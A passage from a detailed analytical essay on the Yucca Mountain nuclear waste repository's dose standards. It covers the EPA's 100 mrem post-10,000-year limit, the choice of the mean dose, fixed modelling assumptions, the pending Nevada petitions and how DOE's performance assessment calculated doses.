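Under a limit of 100 mrem, these results pass if the regulator uses the median and fail if it uses the mean. The median would still be 10 mrem even if the worst run gave two million. In general, almost half the runs can exceed the limit by any amount and the results will still pass a test based on the median.

Whether the repository passes also depends on the limit. A mean of 209 mrem would have passed at 350 mrem, and the worst run would have had to exceed 3,410 mrem to push the mean over that limit. At 100 mrem, the mean is over the limit if the worst run exceeds 910 mrem.

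The EPA had preferred the median for the period after 10,000 years because a few extreme runs can pull the mean far from most of the results. Modellers often allow for ignorance by making pessimistic assumptions, and several of these together can produce a huge dose that hardly anyone expects. Commenters replied that the median was too lax because it ignored the cases that would hurt people. They also pointed out that the Academy's committee had recommended the mean. The EPA had just lost a lawsuit for departing from the committee's advice, and in the final rule it adopted the mean for the whole million years.

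The mean is also the better measure of risk. If the chance of cancer is proportional to dose, a person's overall chance depends on the average dose across all possible futures, weighted by their likelihood. The EPA assumed 5.75 fatal cancers for every 10,000 rem (one rem is 1,000 mrem). In the example, the mean of 209 mrem gives a yearly risk of about 120 in a million, while using the median would give about 6 in a million.

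A limit on the mean dose still allows large doses in some runs. If nine runs gave zero and one gave 990 mrem, the mean would be 99 mrem and the repository would pass.

### Where 100 came from

The EPA took its final limit from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a body of specialists whose recommendations many governments use. In 1990 the ICRP recommended that members of the public receive no more than 100 mrem a year from all artificial sources together, excluding medical treatment, accidents and exposure at work. It gave two reasons, which the EPA quotes: estimates of harm to health suggested a limit not much above 100 mrem, and natural radiation other than radon gives people about 100 mrem a year, or at least twice that in some places at high altitude. The ICRP repeated the recommendation in 2007. The European Union requires its members to apply the limit, and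 the NRC and DOE use it in their own rules.

The EPA acknowledged that its new limit therefore still rested indirectly on natural radiation. But regulators already used 100 mrem as a limit for people alive today, which made it much easier to defend than a limit based on the difference in natural radiation between Colorado and one valley in Nevada.

The EPA estimates that a dose of 100 mrem a year carries a 57.5 in a million risk of fatal cancer for each year of exposure, or about 4 in 1,000 over a 70-year life. The Congressional Research Service notes that the EPA has repeatedly treated lifetime risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 as protective. The new limit therefore allows a risk about forty times the top of that range. Critics said that no regulator would accept such a risk today. By the same calculation, 15 mrem a year carries a lifetime risk of about 6 in 10,000, which is also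 above the range but by much less.

The EPA answered that nobody should read the later limit strictly as a level of risk, because cancer rates depend on diet, medicine and much else that will change. This is true, but it fits badly with the rest of the rule, which requires DOE to assume that human biology, knowledge and technology stay as they were when it applied for the licence. If the future person is assumed to have a present-day body and medicine, present-day risk estimates apply too.

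### Should a less certain projection face a looser limit?

The EPA's main argument for a higher limit was that projections become less reliable with time. To show this, its staff built a simplified model of the site without drip shields and assumed that just enough waste packages had failed to give a mean dose of 15 mrem in year 10,000. They then ran the model forward to the peak dose, with no further packages failing. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the projected doses was about a hundred times wider at the peak than in year 10,000.

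This analysis showed that uncertainty about how the rock carries waste can grow considerably. The EPA's staff deliberately held the number of failed packages fixed, so the analysis did not test the Academy committee's suggestion that some uncertainties, such as when packages fail, might shrink.

The agency argued that projections for the distant future are so imprecise that a model can't reliably tell a repository that would give people 15 mrem from one that would give them somewhat more. It compared this to finding two neighbouring buildings on a map that shows only the main roads. It also wrote that higher doses in the far future had always been "implicit in the concept of geologic disposal", since the metal packages would eventually fail.

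The EPA cited three international bodies in support.

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, warned that dose criteria may stop being a sound guide to decisions once projections grow too uncertain, and advised caution in applying them after that point.
- The ICRP wrote that, as the time frame lengthens, regulators should make "some allowance" for projected doses above the usual level. It denied that this would reduce the protection of future generations.
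- The Nuclear Energy Agency, which belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, reported a consensus that long-term numerical criteria should serve as references or indicators "rather than as absolute limits in a legal context".

All three support the EPA's view that a dose projected for year 500,000 deserves less trust than one for year 5,000. They give less support to a higher limit, and mostly advised treating the number less rigidly and looking at other evidence as well. France, for example, kept 25 mrem a year after the first 10,000 years but used it as a reference value instead of a strict limit. Switzerland, the only country with a numerical limit extending to a million years, allowed 10 mrem a year at any time, a tenth of the EPA's figure. The EPA replied that other countries allowed for the uncertainty through flexible judgement, but that it had to set a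 legally binding limit and so could allow for it only by choosing a higher number.

Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, gave the EPA some support at a Senate hearing in March 2006, where he spoke only for himself. He said that the length of the compliance period and the choice of whom to protect are closely linked. The EPA's rule protects the reasonably maximally exposed individual (RMEI), a hypothetical person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater and drinks two litres of it a day. The committee had preferred a less cautious choice. Fri thought that keeping both the RMEI and the 15 mrem limit for a million years risked "excessive conservatism", and that a higher limit was one way to avoid it. He did not say whether 350 mrem was the right limit.

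Uncertainty can also be a reason for a stricter limit. Engineers who don't know exactly how much weight a bridge will carry make it stronger. Likewise, if the true dose might be ten times the projected one, a regulator who wants to keep the true dose under 100 mrem should require a projected dose below 10 mrem.

The mean already does some of this work. Suppose the projected doses follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Then

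mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. If the 95th percentile is 100 times the 5th, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. If the 95th percentile is 10,000 times the 5th, the mean is about 50 times the median. DOE's result would therefore get worse as its uncertainty grew, even if the typical projection stayed the same. The EPA made a related point when it warned that the risk implied by a distant projection might be overstated because it partly reflects uncertainty. This is probably the best reason not to hold the mean to 15 mrem for a million years.

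However, the mean reflects only the uncertainty that modellers include in the calculation. If every run contains the same mistake, such as a missing form of corrosion, the results will be wrong but no more spread out. Only a margin below the limit protects against such errors. If a shared mistake makes every projected dose ten times too low, a repository that just meets a 15 mrem limit would give people 150 mrem a year, and one that just meets a 100 mrem limit would give them 1,000. The case for a stricter limit therefore depends on how likely such large errors are. The EPA's test could not measure this because it varied the inputs of a single model.

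DOE estimated that the highest mean dose would be about 2 mrem a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. By that estimate, the repository would have met even a 15 mrem limit throughout. The higher limit gave DOE more room for error, since its estimate could be 50 times too low before the repository exceeded the limit, instead of about seven times.

### Less protection for people who live later

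Under the rule, a dose of 50 mrem would be unlawful in year 9,900 and lawful in year 10,100, though neither the person nor the waste would change much in between. The EPA had kept year 10,000 as the dividing line because of precedent, rather than work out when the projections become unreliable. Critics said that the rule openly gave later generations less protection, and that the EPA had designed it to make compliance easier for DOE.

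The EPA replied by citing the Academy's report. The committee had written that a uniform limit would fit the principle that future people should face no greater risks than people would accept today. But it added that whether to adopt this "or some other expression" of fairness between generations was a matter for social judgement. The EPA argued that the country makes such judgements through rulemaking, with hearings and public comment. It said it remained committed to protecting future generations, but that there was no consensus about what people today owe them or for how long. In its view, a dose that regulators consider safe for the public today would not harm the quality of life of people hundreds of thousands of years from now. It called the protection from the two limits "comparable, if not identical".

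The Academy's report does leave the agency this choice, but the reply is weaker as a defence of the result. The EPA's general standard limits the dose to people living near a waste repository to 15 mrem a year for the first 10,000 years. People in the far future would get the level of protection that regulators now consider adequate for all artificial sources combined, which is less than they now require for a repository. They would also have had no say in the decision and no benefit from the electricity.

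The agency kept the 15 mrem limit for the early period partly in case packages failed sooner than expected, since DOE's estimates of their lifetimes relied heavily on extrapolation from laboratory tests. But the agency also thought it might be "highly unlikely, if not impossible" for doses to exceed 15 mrem in the first 10,000 years without exceeding 100 mrem later. If so, the later limit would determine whether the repository complied over the whole million years, and meeting the early limit would mainly show that Yucca Mountain met the same standard as other American repositories.

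### One source and the whole allowance

The ICRP's 100 mrem limit covers all artificial sources together, so regulators usually allow any single source only part of it, a practice called apportionment. The EPA allowed the repository the entire amount, and commenters objected that somebody might build another source of radiation nearby in the next million years.

The EPA replied that the Academy had discussed apportionment but had not recommended it for Yucca Mountain. It added that other sources now in the area contribute very little by comparison, and that the Academy had advised against speculating about future societies. It also cited the NRC's general rules, which allow a single licensee to expose members of the public to up to 100 mrem a year, although some kinds of facility must meet lower limits. Finally, it noted that the IAEA had accepted that the usual criteria cannot apply indefinitely.

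The point about present conditions is the most persuasive, because the rule also relies on present conditions for people's diets and wells. But the agency treated the far future as too uncertain for a 15 mrem limit, which conflicts with its assumption that nobody would add another significant source of radiation during that time. The IAEA passage doesn't settle the matter, because the IAEA urges caution in applying criteria to distant times but does not recommend giving one facility the full allowance.

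### The NRC's matching rule

By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) licensing rules for the site had to be consistent with the EPA's limits. *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) adopted the EPA's 100 mrem limit and its use of the arithmetic mean, and took effect on 13 April 2009. The NRC had published its proposal in September 2005, weeks after the EPA's, and received more than 3,000 nearly identical objections that the EPA's proposed limits were inadequate and that the NRC was acting before those limits were final.

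Nevada argued that meeting the EPA's limits should be necessary but not sufficient, and asked the NRC to add stricter requirements of its own. The state also wanted the option of looking past a million years if projected doses were still rising then. The NRC replied to both requests that the law required it to follow the EPA, and that complaints about the limits should go to the EPA.

The state's other main objection was procedural. The rule fixed several technical assumptions in advance, for instance that DOE could represent the climate after 10,000 years by constant conditions. Nevada counted eight such assumptions and called them factual findings about one site. It said it had a legal right to contest such findings before judges at the licensing hearing, and that the NRC could not remove them from the hearing by writing them into a rule.

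The NRC replied that the assumptions were instructions for carrying out a test, not findings of fact. They were meant to keep the analysis within reasonable bounds, and courts give agencies wide discretion to settle such matters by rule. The NRC added that public comment gave every scientific viewpoint an equal chance to be heard. If new evidence made an assumption obsolete, anyone could petition to change the rule, and a party to the hearing could ask for a waiver.

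The NRC's legal position looks strong, but Nevada had identified a real drawback. At the hearing, Nevada's experts could challenge how DOE had applied a fixed assumption, but they could not argue that the assumption itself was wrong unless they won a waiver.

### The petitions that nobody has decided

In its *Petition for Review* (2008), the State of Nevada asked the D.C. Circuit to review the EPA's new rule. The petition is dated 10 October, five days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register. In 2009 the state brought a second case, against the NRC's rule.

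The EPA would probably have had a better case than in 2004. It had now started from the peak dose and adjusted the limit for reasons of policy, which is close to what the judges had suggested. It would also be hard to show that the EPA had contradicted the Academy's committee, which had expressly declined to recommend any level of risk. Opponents could still point out that the committee had offered a range of yearly risk, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, as a starting point, and that the 100 mrem limit, unlike the 15 mrem limit, falls well outside that range.

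The court has never heard these arguments. On 3 March 2010 DOE moved to withdraw its licence application, and a week later the State of Nevada (2010) asked the judges to put both cases on hold. They agreed on 12 March, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth Joint Status Report*. In 2016 they extended the hold at the parties' joint request and told Nevada to keep reporting every 90 days.

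In November 2022, the State of Nevada (2022) reported that both cases were on hold because DOE's application was still pending. This is the latest filing on the state's page for the EPA case, and there is no sign of a ruling since. The 100 mrem limit therefore remains in force, and no court has ruled on it. Portuondo describes a bill from Nevada's senators, the Jobs, Not Waste Act, that would permanently block the site. If Congress passes it, the petitions will probably end without a decision.

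## What the analysis was told to assume or leave out

A person's dose in year 500,000 depends on where they live, what they eat, where their water comes from and whether anyone has drilled into the mountain by then. Nobody can learn these things by studying rock or metal, so the EPA and the NRC wrote assumptions about them into their rules. The rules also set out which physical events DOE could ignore. DOE could hardly have calculated a dose without these assumptions, but its result applies to a hypothetical person living under partly hypothetical conditions.

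### People stay as they were in 2008

DOE must assume that the site's geology, hydrology and climate will change over time, within cautious but reasonable bounds, and that people, their technology and their society will stay as they were in June 2008.

Geologists can use traces of past earthquakes and ice ages to put bounds on future ones, and the EPA considered the last two million years or so the best-preserved part of that record. No comparable evidence puts bounds on future changes in farming or medicine, which is why the Academy's committee had recommended basing assumptions about people on the present. The EPA agreed, adding that a licensing decision based on many speculative societies would be extraordinarily difficult to make and would not demonstrably protect anyone better. It had already used the same approach for WIPP.

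One commenter called it arrogant and insensitive to assume that everyone in the future will be like people today. The EPA conceded that many futures are possible but said it had to limit speculation somewhere. The assumption can work against DOE, which can't count on a future cure for cancer or on people routinely filtering their well water. But DOE also doesn't have to consider people who are more sensitive to radiation, or who grow much more of their own food.

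### The exposed person

The EPA constructed the RMEI, the hypothetical person whose dose DOE compares with the limits, by choosing values that raise the dose for a few important inputs and average values for the rest. For example, the RMEI drinks two litres of water a day from a well above the most contaminated part of the plume (the groundwater carrying waste from the repository), whereas most people get some of their drink from elsewhere. For diet and way of life, DOE must use averages from surveys of people in Amargosa Valley. The RMEI therefore eats some local food and may keep a garden, but does not grow food for a living.

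Some commenters wanted the analysis to assume a subsistence farmer, who would eat far more food grown with contaminated water. The EPA refused because it found nobody near the site who lived that way. The Paiute and Shoshone tribes asked the EPA to consider their traditional gathering in the area. The EPA replied that the springs they apparently used were about 30 km from the repository and probably drew on a deeper aquifer that the waste was unlikely to reach. It added that the RMEI would live closer and be exposed all year.

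The Academy's committee had preferred to calculate the average risk to a small group of people whose wells might or might not reach the plume. If one person in ten had a contaminated well and received 50 mrem a year, while the others received nothing, the group's average would be 5 mrem. The EPA thought that including so many unexposed people in the average could hide the people most at risk, so it set a stricter test, requiring DOE to assume that the well does reach the plume. One commenter objected that this ignored how unlikely a well was to hit the worst spot. The agency answered that it wanted a reasonable test of the repository and was not predicting who would be exposed.

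Another assumption makes the test easier to pass. Modelling one household's well is very difficult, so the EPA suggested treating the RMEI as a member of a community that shares its water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set that community's use at 3,000 acre-feet a year, about 3.7 billion litres. The RMEI lives above the most contaminated part of the plume but uses water with the average contamination of the shared supply. If the same quantity of waste dissolved in a tenth as much water, each litre would be ten times as contaminated. People in a hamlet with a few wells in the most contaminated part of the plume could therefore receive more than the calculated dose.

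### The controlled area

The dose limits apply only outside a controlled area of up to 300 square kilometres around the repository tunnels. This area may extend 5 km from the repository in most directions and about 18 km (11 miles) to the south, the direction the groundwater flows. The EPA specified the southern boundary to within about 3 millimetres, at latitude 36° 40′ 13.6661″ north.

The rock inside this area counts as part of the disposal system because it delays and dilutes the waste. The government is supposed to keep people out with markers, records and land ownership. But the D.C. Circuit noted that these could not prevent settlement for the whole compliance period, and that a community could feasibly live inside the area and use the groundwater at home. The rule sets no limit on the doses those people would receive.

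The EPA first proposed to put the RMEI at Lathrop Wells, a road junction about 20 km from the repository. It moved the location 2 km closer after learning that Nye County planned to develop the land in between. The county's population projections covered only 20 years, but they were enough to change where the EPA thought people might live. Several commenters wanted the RMEI at the edge of the repository, while another suggested the present farming area, 30 km away.

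### One borehole

People might also drill into the waste. The Academy's committee found no scientific basis for estimating how likely this is in the far future, so DOE cannot weight it by probability and include it in the main analysis. Instead, DOE must separately calculate the consequences of one prescribed drilling accident. An event like this, whose details are set by rule because nobody can predict them, is called a stylised scenario.

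In the EPA's scenario, a crew exploring for groundwater drills straight through a corroded waste package and down to the aquifer. The drillers use methods now common in the region and do not seal the hole carefully. DOE must assume this happens at the earliest time a package would be weak enough for the drillers to go through it without noticing. DOE then calculates how much waste travels down the hole and what dose the RMEI receives 18 km away.

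Originally, DOE had no limit to meet if a waste package would stay recognisable to drillers past year 10,000. The 2008 rule removed this exemption by applying the same two limits as in the main analysis.

The calculation omits the drillers and anyone living beside the hole, who are probably the people an intrusion would harm most. It also omits any waste that the drill brings to the surface. The EPA argued that doses from these sources depend on how people drill, so they are a poor measure of how well the repository contains waste. Leaving them out is a sensible way to test a design.

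Commenters disagreed about whether the single-borehole scenario was too harsh or too mild. Some said that anyone looking for water would drill in the valleys, where it is easier to reach, not on the ridge. Others thought DOE should assume several boreholes, or deliberate drilling into the repository. The EPA accepted that the mountain has few resources worth drilling for, but kept the scenario as a test of whether the repository could withstand a modest breach. It also let the NRC ask for more scenarios. Ten holes through ten similar packages would release roughly ten times as much waste as one, so the result for a single borehole is easy to scale up.

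### Events too unlikely to count

For the main analysis, DOE began with a deliberately broad list of features, events and processes (FEPs) that might affect the repository, such as rock fractures, earthquakes and corrosion. It could drop any item that was too improbable or that would not significantly change the results.

The threshold for improbability is a chance of 1 in 100 million per year. If an event has a constant yearly chance p, its chance of happening at least once in t years is

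1 − (1 − p)^t,

which is close to p × t when the result is small. Some commenters argued that because the compliance period had become 100 times longer, the threshold should become 100 times lower.

| Yearly chance | Chance in 10,000 years | Chance in 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (the rule) | 0.01% | about 1% |
| 1 in 10 billion (the commenters' proposal) | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

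The commenters also said that a lower threshold would do no harm, because the analysis multiplies each consequence by its probability. The EPA replied that nobody could estimate probabilities that low. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 billion would have less than an even chance of happening in the Earth's history, and the rocks at the site are only 10 to 12 million years old. The EPA also noted that the Academy's committee had suggested a volcanic risk of 1 in 100 million per year might be low enough to ignore.

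The EPA's argument about evidence is strong, but it also raises doubts about the existing threshold. If a type of event has not happened in 10 million years, that alone shows with 95% confidence only that its yearly chance is below about 1 in 3 million, which is about 30 times the threshold. To exclude such an event, geologists also need to understand what causes it or have evidence from elsewhere.

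The EPA excluded eruptions of the kind that formed Yucca Mountain, which laid down rock more than 6,000 feet thick. None has occurred there for about 10 million years. The agency also argued that volcanism in the area has since been much milder, and that a cataclysmic eruption would change the geology too much to be a reasonable test of the repository. DOE still had to consider the milder eruptions.

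Leaving out one event at the threshold would rarely decide whether the repository passes. Suppose the event would permanently raise the dose by 1,000 mrem a year. The chance that it has happened by year 10,000 is 0.01%, so it adds 0.1 mrem to the mean annual dose. By year one million the chance is about 1%, and it adds about 10 mrem, a tenth of the limit. But DOE can leave out every event below the threshold. If it left out ten unrelated events, each just below the threshold, the chance that at least one would happen within a million years would be almost 10%.

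### Slow processes after year 10,000

DOE can also leave out a likely process if it has little effect on the results. It judges this mainly over the first 10,000 years, which is a problem when the process is slow. Corrosion that removes a thousandth of a millimetre of metal every century removes only a tenth of a millimetre in 10,000 years, but a centimetre in a million years.

For the period after 10,000 years, the EPA required DOE to keep everything from its 10,000-year analysis and to include four processes even if it had excluded them earlier. The rules also limit how much of each process DOE must consider.

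- **Earthquakes:** damage to the tunnels and waste packages, and any rise in the water table.
- **Volcanism:** magma that hits the repository directly and damages the packages or the waste in them.
- **Climate change:** increased flow of water through the repository.
- **General corrosion:** gradual thinning over the whole surface of the metal, for which DOE may use a constant rate.

The EPA added the rise in the water table to the final rule because the Academy's committee had mentioned it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an earlier National Research Council study had concluded that an earthquake could raise the water table by a few tens of metres at most. The planned tunnels are about 300 metres above it.

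DOE can still leave out any other process that it found insignificant in the first 10,000 years, even if it might matter later. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked about corrosion by microbes and criticality, a nuclear chain reaction in the buried waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) confirmed that DOE would have to include them after 10,000 years only if it had included them in the first 10,000. The EPA had considered letting the NRC add further processes, but decided that searching for them could become highly speculative and that DOE needed to know in advance what to analyse.

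DOE rechecked the items it had dropped and concluded that none would matter later. It told the EPA that some were minor compared with processes already in the analysis, that others would weaken as the repository cooled, and that others would lower the peak dose by making packages leak earlier and more gradually. DOE also concluded that every criticality scenario fell below the probability threshold.

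This evidence is useful, but it comes from the applicant. Fixing these physical assumptions by rule is also harder to justify than fixing assumptions about society, because scientists can study how microbes attack metal or how rock changes when heated, and a hearing could have considered new results.

### A constant climate

After year 10,000, DOE does not have to model the wetter and drier periods of the ice-age cycle. Each run of its model can use one constant rate of deep percolation, the flow of water down through the rock to the repository, for the remaining 990,000 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission specified a range of 10 to 100 millimetres a year for this rate, with a mean of 37.

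The range does reflect past changes in climate. The NRC used a study by its research centre in San Antonio, which reconstructed sequences of ice ages from changes in the Earth's orbit and estimated how much water would soak in at about 16,000 points on the mountain. Two climate reconstructions gave average rates of 41 and 44 millimetres. The NRC adopted the distribution with the lower average and cut off its extremes, which reduced the average to 37. Some of the work was a response to criticism, including one commenter's objection that the proposed range relied on data that government geologists were under investigation for falsifying. The agency answered that it had its own model and field measurements.

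Other commenters worried that the analysis would leave out the swings between wet and dry climates. They thought packages might corrode faster in a dry period, and the next wet period could then wash out the exposed waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the type of corrosion they had in mind mostly threatens hot packages in the first few thousand years. A layer of rock above the repository also smooths out short bursts of water. The Commission's own simulations gave similar doses with constant and changing climates.

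That result is partly an effect of averaging. If each of 100 runs has a brief spike of 200 mrem in a different century, each spike raises the mean for its century by only 2 mrem. The mean is still a fair measure of risk for someone who might live at any of those times, but the people alive during the actual spike would receive the full 200 mrem.

One commenter expected global warming to bring more extreme storms, while others cited research suggesting that it would delay the next ice age by roughly 500,000 years and keep the mountain dry. The EPA doubted that more research would ever settle the timing. A broad range therefore seems better justified than a detailed forecast, and the comparison with a changing climate gives some reason to think that little was lost by using one.

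### If farming moves closer

In the 2004 lawsuit, Nevada argued that people would probably settle and grow food much closer to the repository than 18 km. The EPA answered that growing food there would cost too much. According to the D.C. Circuit, the EPA's figures showed that irrigation was uneconomical where the water was more than 300 feet down, as it generally is closer to the mountain. People there might drink the groundwater but would not water crops with it. DOE had estimated that someone at 5 km who only drank the water would receive a lower dose than someone at 20 km who also ate food grown with it.

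An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the assumption about irrigation. In it, water at 5 km is twice as contaminated as water at 18 km.

| Where and how the person lives | Dose from water | Dose from food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 km away, with irrigation | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 km away, without irrigation | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 km away, with irrigation | 8 | 12 | 20 |

As long as nobody irrigates at 5 km, the person at 18 km receives the higher dose and is the cautious choice. If cheaper energy or a more valuable crop made deep wells worth the cost, a farmer at 5 km would receive twice that person's dose. DOE would not have to consider this farmer, because its analysis must assume present technology and ways of living. The D.C. Circuit called it "odd" to assume that current conditions would last indefinitely. But Nevada had not challenged that point, and the court upheld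 the boundary.

DOE must allow for a wetter climate sending more water through the mountain. That climate could also change where people farm, but the analysis assumes that the person downstream has the same diet and habits as people in today's desert community.

A fixed assumption prevents either side from picking the future that suits it. If the NRC had let the parties argue about the farmer at 5 km, Nevada's experts could have said that someone was almost certain to irrigate there at some point in a million years. DOE's experts could have replied that a society with energy cheap enough to do so would also test its water. The judges would have had no evidence with which to choose between them.

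But that only justifies fixing some assumption. A rule that put an irrigating farmer at 5 km would be just as definite and much stricter. The EPA chose present conditions because they required the least speculation and the Academy had recommended them. This is a reasonable basis for a test every party can apply in the same way, but it doesn't show that real people will receive no higher a dose than the RMEI.

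The later limit of 100 mrem a year leaves some room for such differences. If DOE's estimate of a peak mean dose of about 2 mrem a year is right, a farmer could receive ten times that dose and still be well below the limit.

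## How the dose was calculated

DOE calculated the dose with a chain of computer models that follow water from the top of the ridge to a well 18 km away. Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory, described the final version in *Total System Performance Assessment Model/Analysis for the License Application* (2008). According to IAEA training slides, that document is 4,272 pages long, and its inputs came from another 11,843 pages of technical reports.

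The chain has eight main components. Many are simplified versions of more detailed models, which would take too long to run thousands of times. Each component uses results from earlier ones, so a mistake about rainfall or corrosion can affect the calculated dose.

### From rain to the tunnels

The climate model supplies rainfall and temperature. The infiltration model combines these with soil, slope and vegetation to estimate how much water sinks below the surface. The flow model uses that estimate and the properties of the rock to calculate how much water reaches the repository and where. The seepage model calculates how much of it drips into the tunnels.

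The averages below, in millimetres a year, come from the NRC staff's review, as quoted in the NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review*. The first column of figures is for the wetter climate that DOE expected for most of the first 10,000 years.

| Stage | First 10,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and snow | 297 | not needed |
| Water sinking into the ground | 21 | not needed |
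| Water reaching the repository's depth | 22 | 32 |
| Water dripping into tunnels, no earthquake damage | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Water dripping into tunnels, with earthquake damage | 2.3 | 15.5 |

After year 10,000 the calculation starts from the third row, because the NRC's rule prescribes the flow at that depth. (DOE's 32 mm is below the 37 mm in the final rule, which came out after DOE had applied.)

The infiltration model gave 39 mm for the second row. DOE reduced this to 21 mm when it allowed for uncertainty in infiltration, which nearly halved the water entering the later steps of the calculation.

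Most of the water that reaches the repository's depth doesn't drip into a tunnel. Capillary forces hold it in the rock's narrow pores and cracks, so it tends to flow around a large opening. The rock diverts water best when the water arrives slowly, and a layer of softer rock higher up helps by evening out the pulses that follow storms. The rock diverts less water once a tunnel has collapsed, as the last row of the table shows. DOE assumed that no water drips in while the tunnel wall is hotter than 100 °C.

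### Through the metal

The corrosion models use the temperature, humidity, dripping rate and water chemistry in the tunnels to calculate when each drip shield and waste package opens and how large the openings are. The shields are titanium, and the packages have an outer shell of Alloy 22, a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy. A thin oxide film protects both metals. DOE considered four main ways the packages could fail.

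- **General corrosion** slowly thins the whole surface. Even in a pessimistic projection, it first opens a package after about 560,000 years. It opens about 10% of the packages within a million years.
- **Localised corrosion** attacks small spots, and needs hot water of the wrong chemistry on the metal. DOE found that this could happen mainly in the first 12,000 years, when it expected the shields to keep the packages dry.
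- **Stress corrosion cracking** makes fine cracks where the metal is under tension. DOE expected it to start in packages of commercial fuel after 200,000 to 300,000 years, or much earlier if earthquakes dented them.
- **Hidden defects** from manufacture or handling could make a package fail early. DOE's median estimate was about 4 chances in 100,000 for each package, or 0.4 defective packages in every 10,000.

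Water can't flow through the fine cracks, so dissolved waste can escape only by diffusing slowly along a film of moisture. But a hole left by general corrosion lets water flow in and carry the waste out.

DOE expected general corrosion to open the shields well before it opened the packages, but it put the chance of a shield failing this way before year 230,000 at only 1 in 10,000. However, a standing shield leaves the package room to move, and DOE found that earthquakes do the most damage while packages can still slide and collide. A collapsed shield restricts that movement.

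### From the waste to the dose

When a package opens, the next models use the amount of water and the size of the openings to calculate how much of each nuclide leaves. They first calculate the chemistry inside the package, then how fast the fuel or glass breaks down. DOE assumed that its own spent fuel, as opposed to commercial fuel, would break down instantly, which is cautious because it exposes all of the fuel's radioactivity to the water at once.

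Even after the fuel breaks down, water can dissolve only a little of its plutonium or neptunium, so the model limits the concentration of each, depending mainly on acidity and carbon dioxide. Much of what dissolves then sticks to rusted steel inside the package. In one run with magma in the tunnels, about 30,000 kg of neptunium-237 was still on the rust after 100,000 years in one of the repository's five regions. Technetium and iodine have no such limit and hardly stick to anything, so they leave almost as soon as water can carry them.

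The transport models calculate when nuclides that leave the tunnels reach the well. Under the northern half of the repository, water can run through fractures to the water table in years to centuries, while under the southern half it passes through porous rock, which takes centuries to millennia. Nuclides that stick to rock take much longer, and plutonium-242 takes hundreds of thousands of years or more in the south. Nuclides that don't stick to rock then move through the aquifer in about 10 to several thousand years. Dissolved americium and thorium can't get through the aquifer within a million years, although some could travel on colloids, tiny particles suspended in the water.

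The last model mixes each year's arrivals into the 3.7 billion litres of water that the rule prescribes. It then multiplies the concentration by a conversion factor that covers drinking, eating and other exposure:

dose = (radioactivity arriving in a year ÷ volume of water) × conversion factor.

The factors are uncertain. With DOE's average factor for technetium-99 in the present climate, about 5 grams arriving each year would give the RMEI a dose of 0.1 mrem a year.

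### Two kinds of uncertainty

One pass through the chain gives the dose for one possible future and one set of inputs. DOE had to repeat the calculation many times because it didn't know which future would happen or which inputs were correct. It kept these two kinds of uncertainty separate.

*Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance, such as when the next large earthquake will strike or which packages have hidden defects. More research wouldn't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing a fixed value, such as how fast Alloy 22 corrodes at a given temperature, and better measurements could reduce it.

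Chance and incomplete knowledge can both make the same hazard uncertain. Whether magma reaches the repository in a given century is a matter of chance, but scientists also disagree about the yearly rate. DOE's range for that rate ran from zero to about 78 in 100 million.

DOE treated 392 inputs as epistemically uncertain and gave each a probability distribution. Testing every combination of just one high and one low value per input would take about 10¹¹⁸ runs. DOE instead used Latin hypercube sampling to choose 300 combinations. This method divides each input's distribution into 300 slices of equal probability and draws one value from each slice. It then shuffles the values and combines them with those of the other inputs. The 300 combinations therefore include a value from every slice of every distribution, whereas ordinary random sampling could miss some slices.

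The analysis could use fewer samples than inputs because only a handful of the inputs have much effect on the dose. In *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment*, Hansen, Brooks and colleagues describe a test that repeated the analysis with three independent samples of 300, using a nearly final version of the model. The means and percentiles were similar each time. A larger sample would therefore have changed little, though the test could not show whether the 392 input distributions were right.

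### The formula

For each of the 300 samples, DOE averaged the dose over all the chance events. Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry (2011), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in performance assessment*, give the expected dose as an integral. In slightly simpler notation it is

E(t | e) = ∫ D(t | a, e) p(a | e) da

where

- t is the number of years after closure;
- a is one possible future, meaning a list of every earthquake, intrusion of magma and early failure, with its time and size;
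- e is one sampled set of values for the 392 uncertain inputs;
- D(t | a, e) is the yearly dose to the RMEI at time t if that future happens and those values are correct;
- p(a | e) is the probability density of that future, given those values;
- E(t | e) is the expected yearly dose, averaged over all possible futures.

The integral multiplies the dose in each future by its probability and adds up the results. The mean dose, which DOE compares with the limit, is the average over the 300 samples:

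M(t) = [E(t | e₁) + E(t | e₂) + … + E(t | e₃₀₀)] / 300.

Here is an example with three samples instead of 300 and magma as the only hazard. The figures are invented.

| Sample | Yearly rate | Chance by year 10,000 | Dose if it has happened | Expected dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 in 100 million | 0.00005 | 400 mrem | 0.02 mrem |
| 2 | 2 in 100 million | 0.0002 | 1,000 mrem | 0.2 mrem |
| 3 | 10 in 100 million | 0.001 | 2,000 mrem | 2 mrem |

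The mean is 0.74 mrem, and nearly all of it comes from the third sample. Nobody in any of these futures would receive that dose, because the dose is either zero or at least 400 mrem.

A full list of futures with every mix of events would be unmanageable, so DOE split the calculation into seven modelling cases and added up their doses:

- no disruption at all;
- early failure of packages;
- early failure of drip shields;
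- magma entering the tunnels;
- a volcano erupting through the repository;
- earthquake shaking;
- movement along a fault that cuts through the tunnels.

This method works if the events don't make each other much worse. It counts some waste packages twice, for example when an earthquake breaks one that magma later destroys. The NRC's staff accepted the method partly because double counting slightly overstates the dose.

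### How a disaster shrinks in the average

Suppose an event has a yearly rate of 1.7 in 100 million, which is about the order of magnitude that DOE used for magma reaching the repository. The chance that it happens by year 10,000 is

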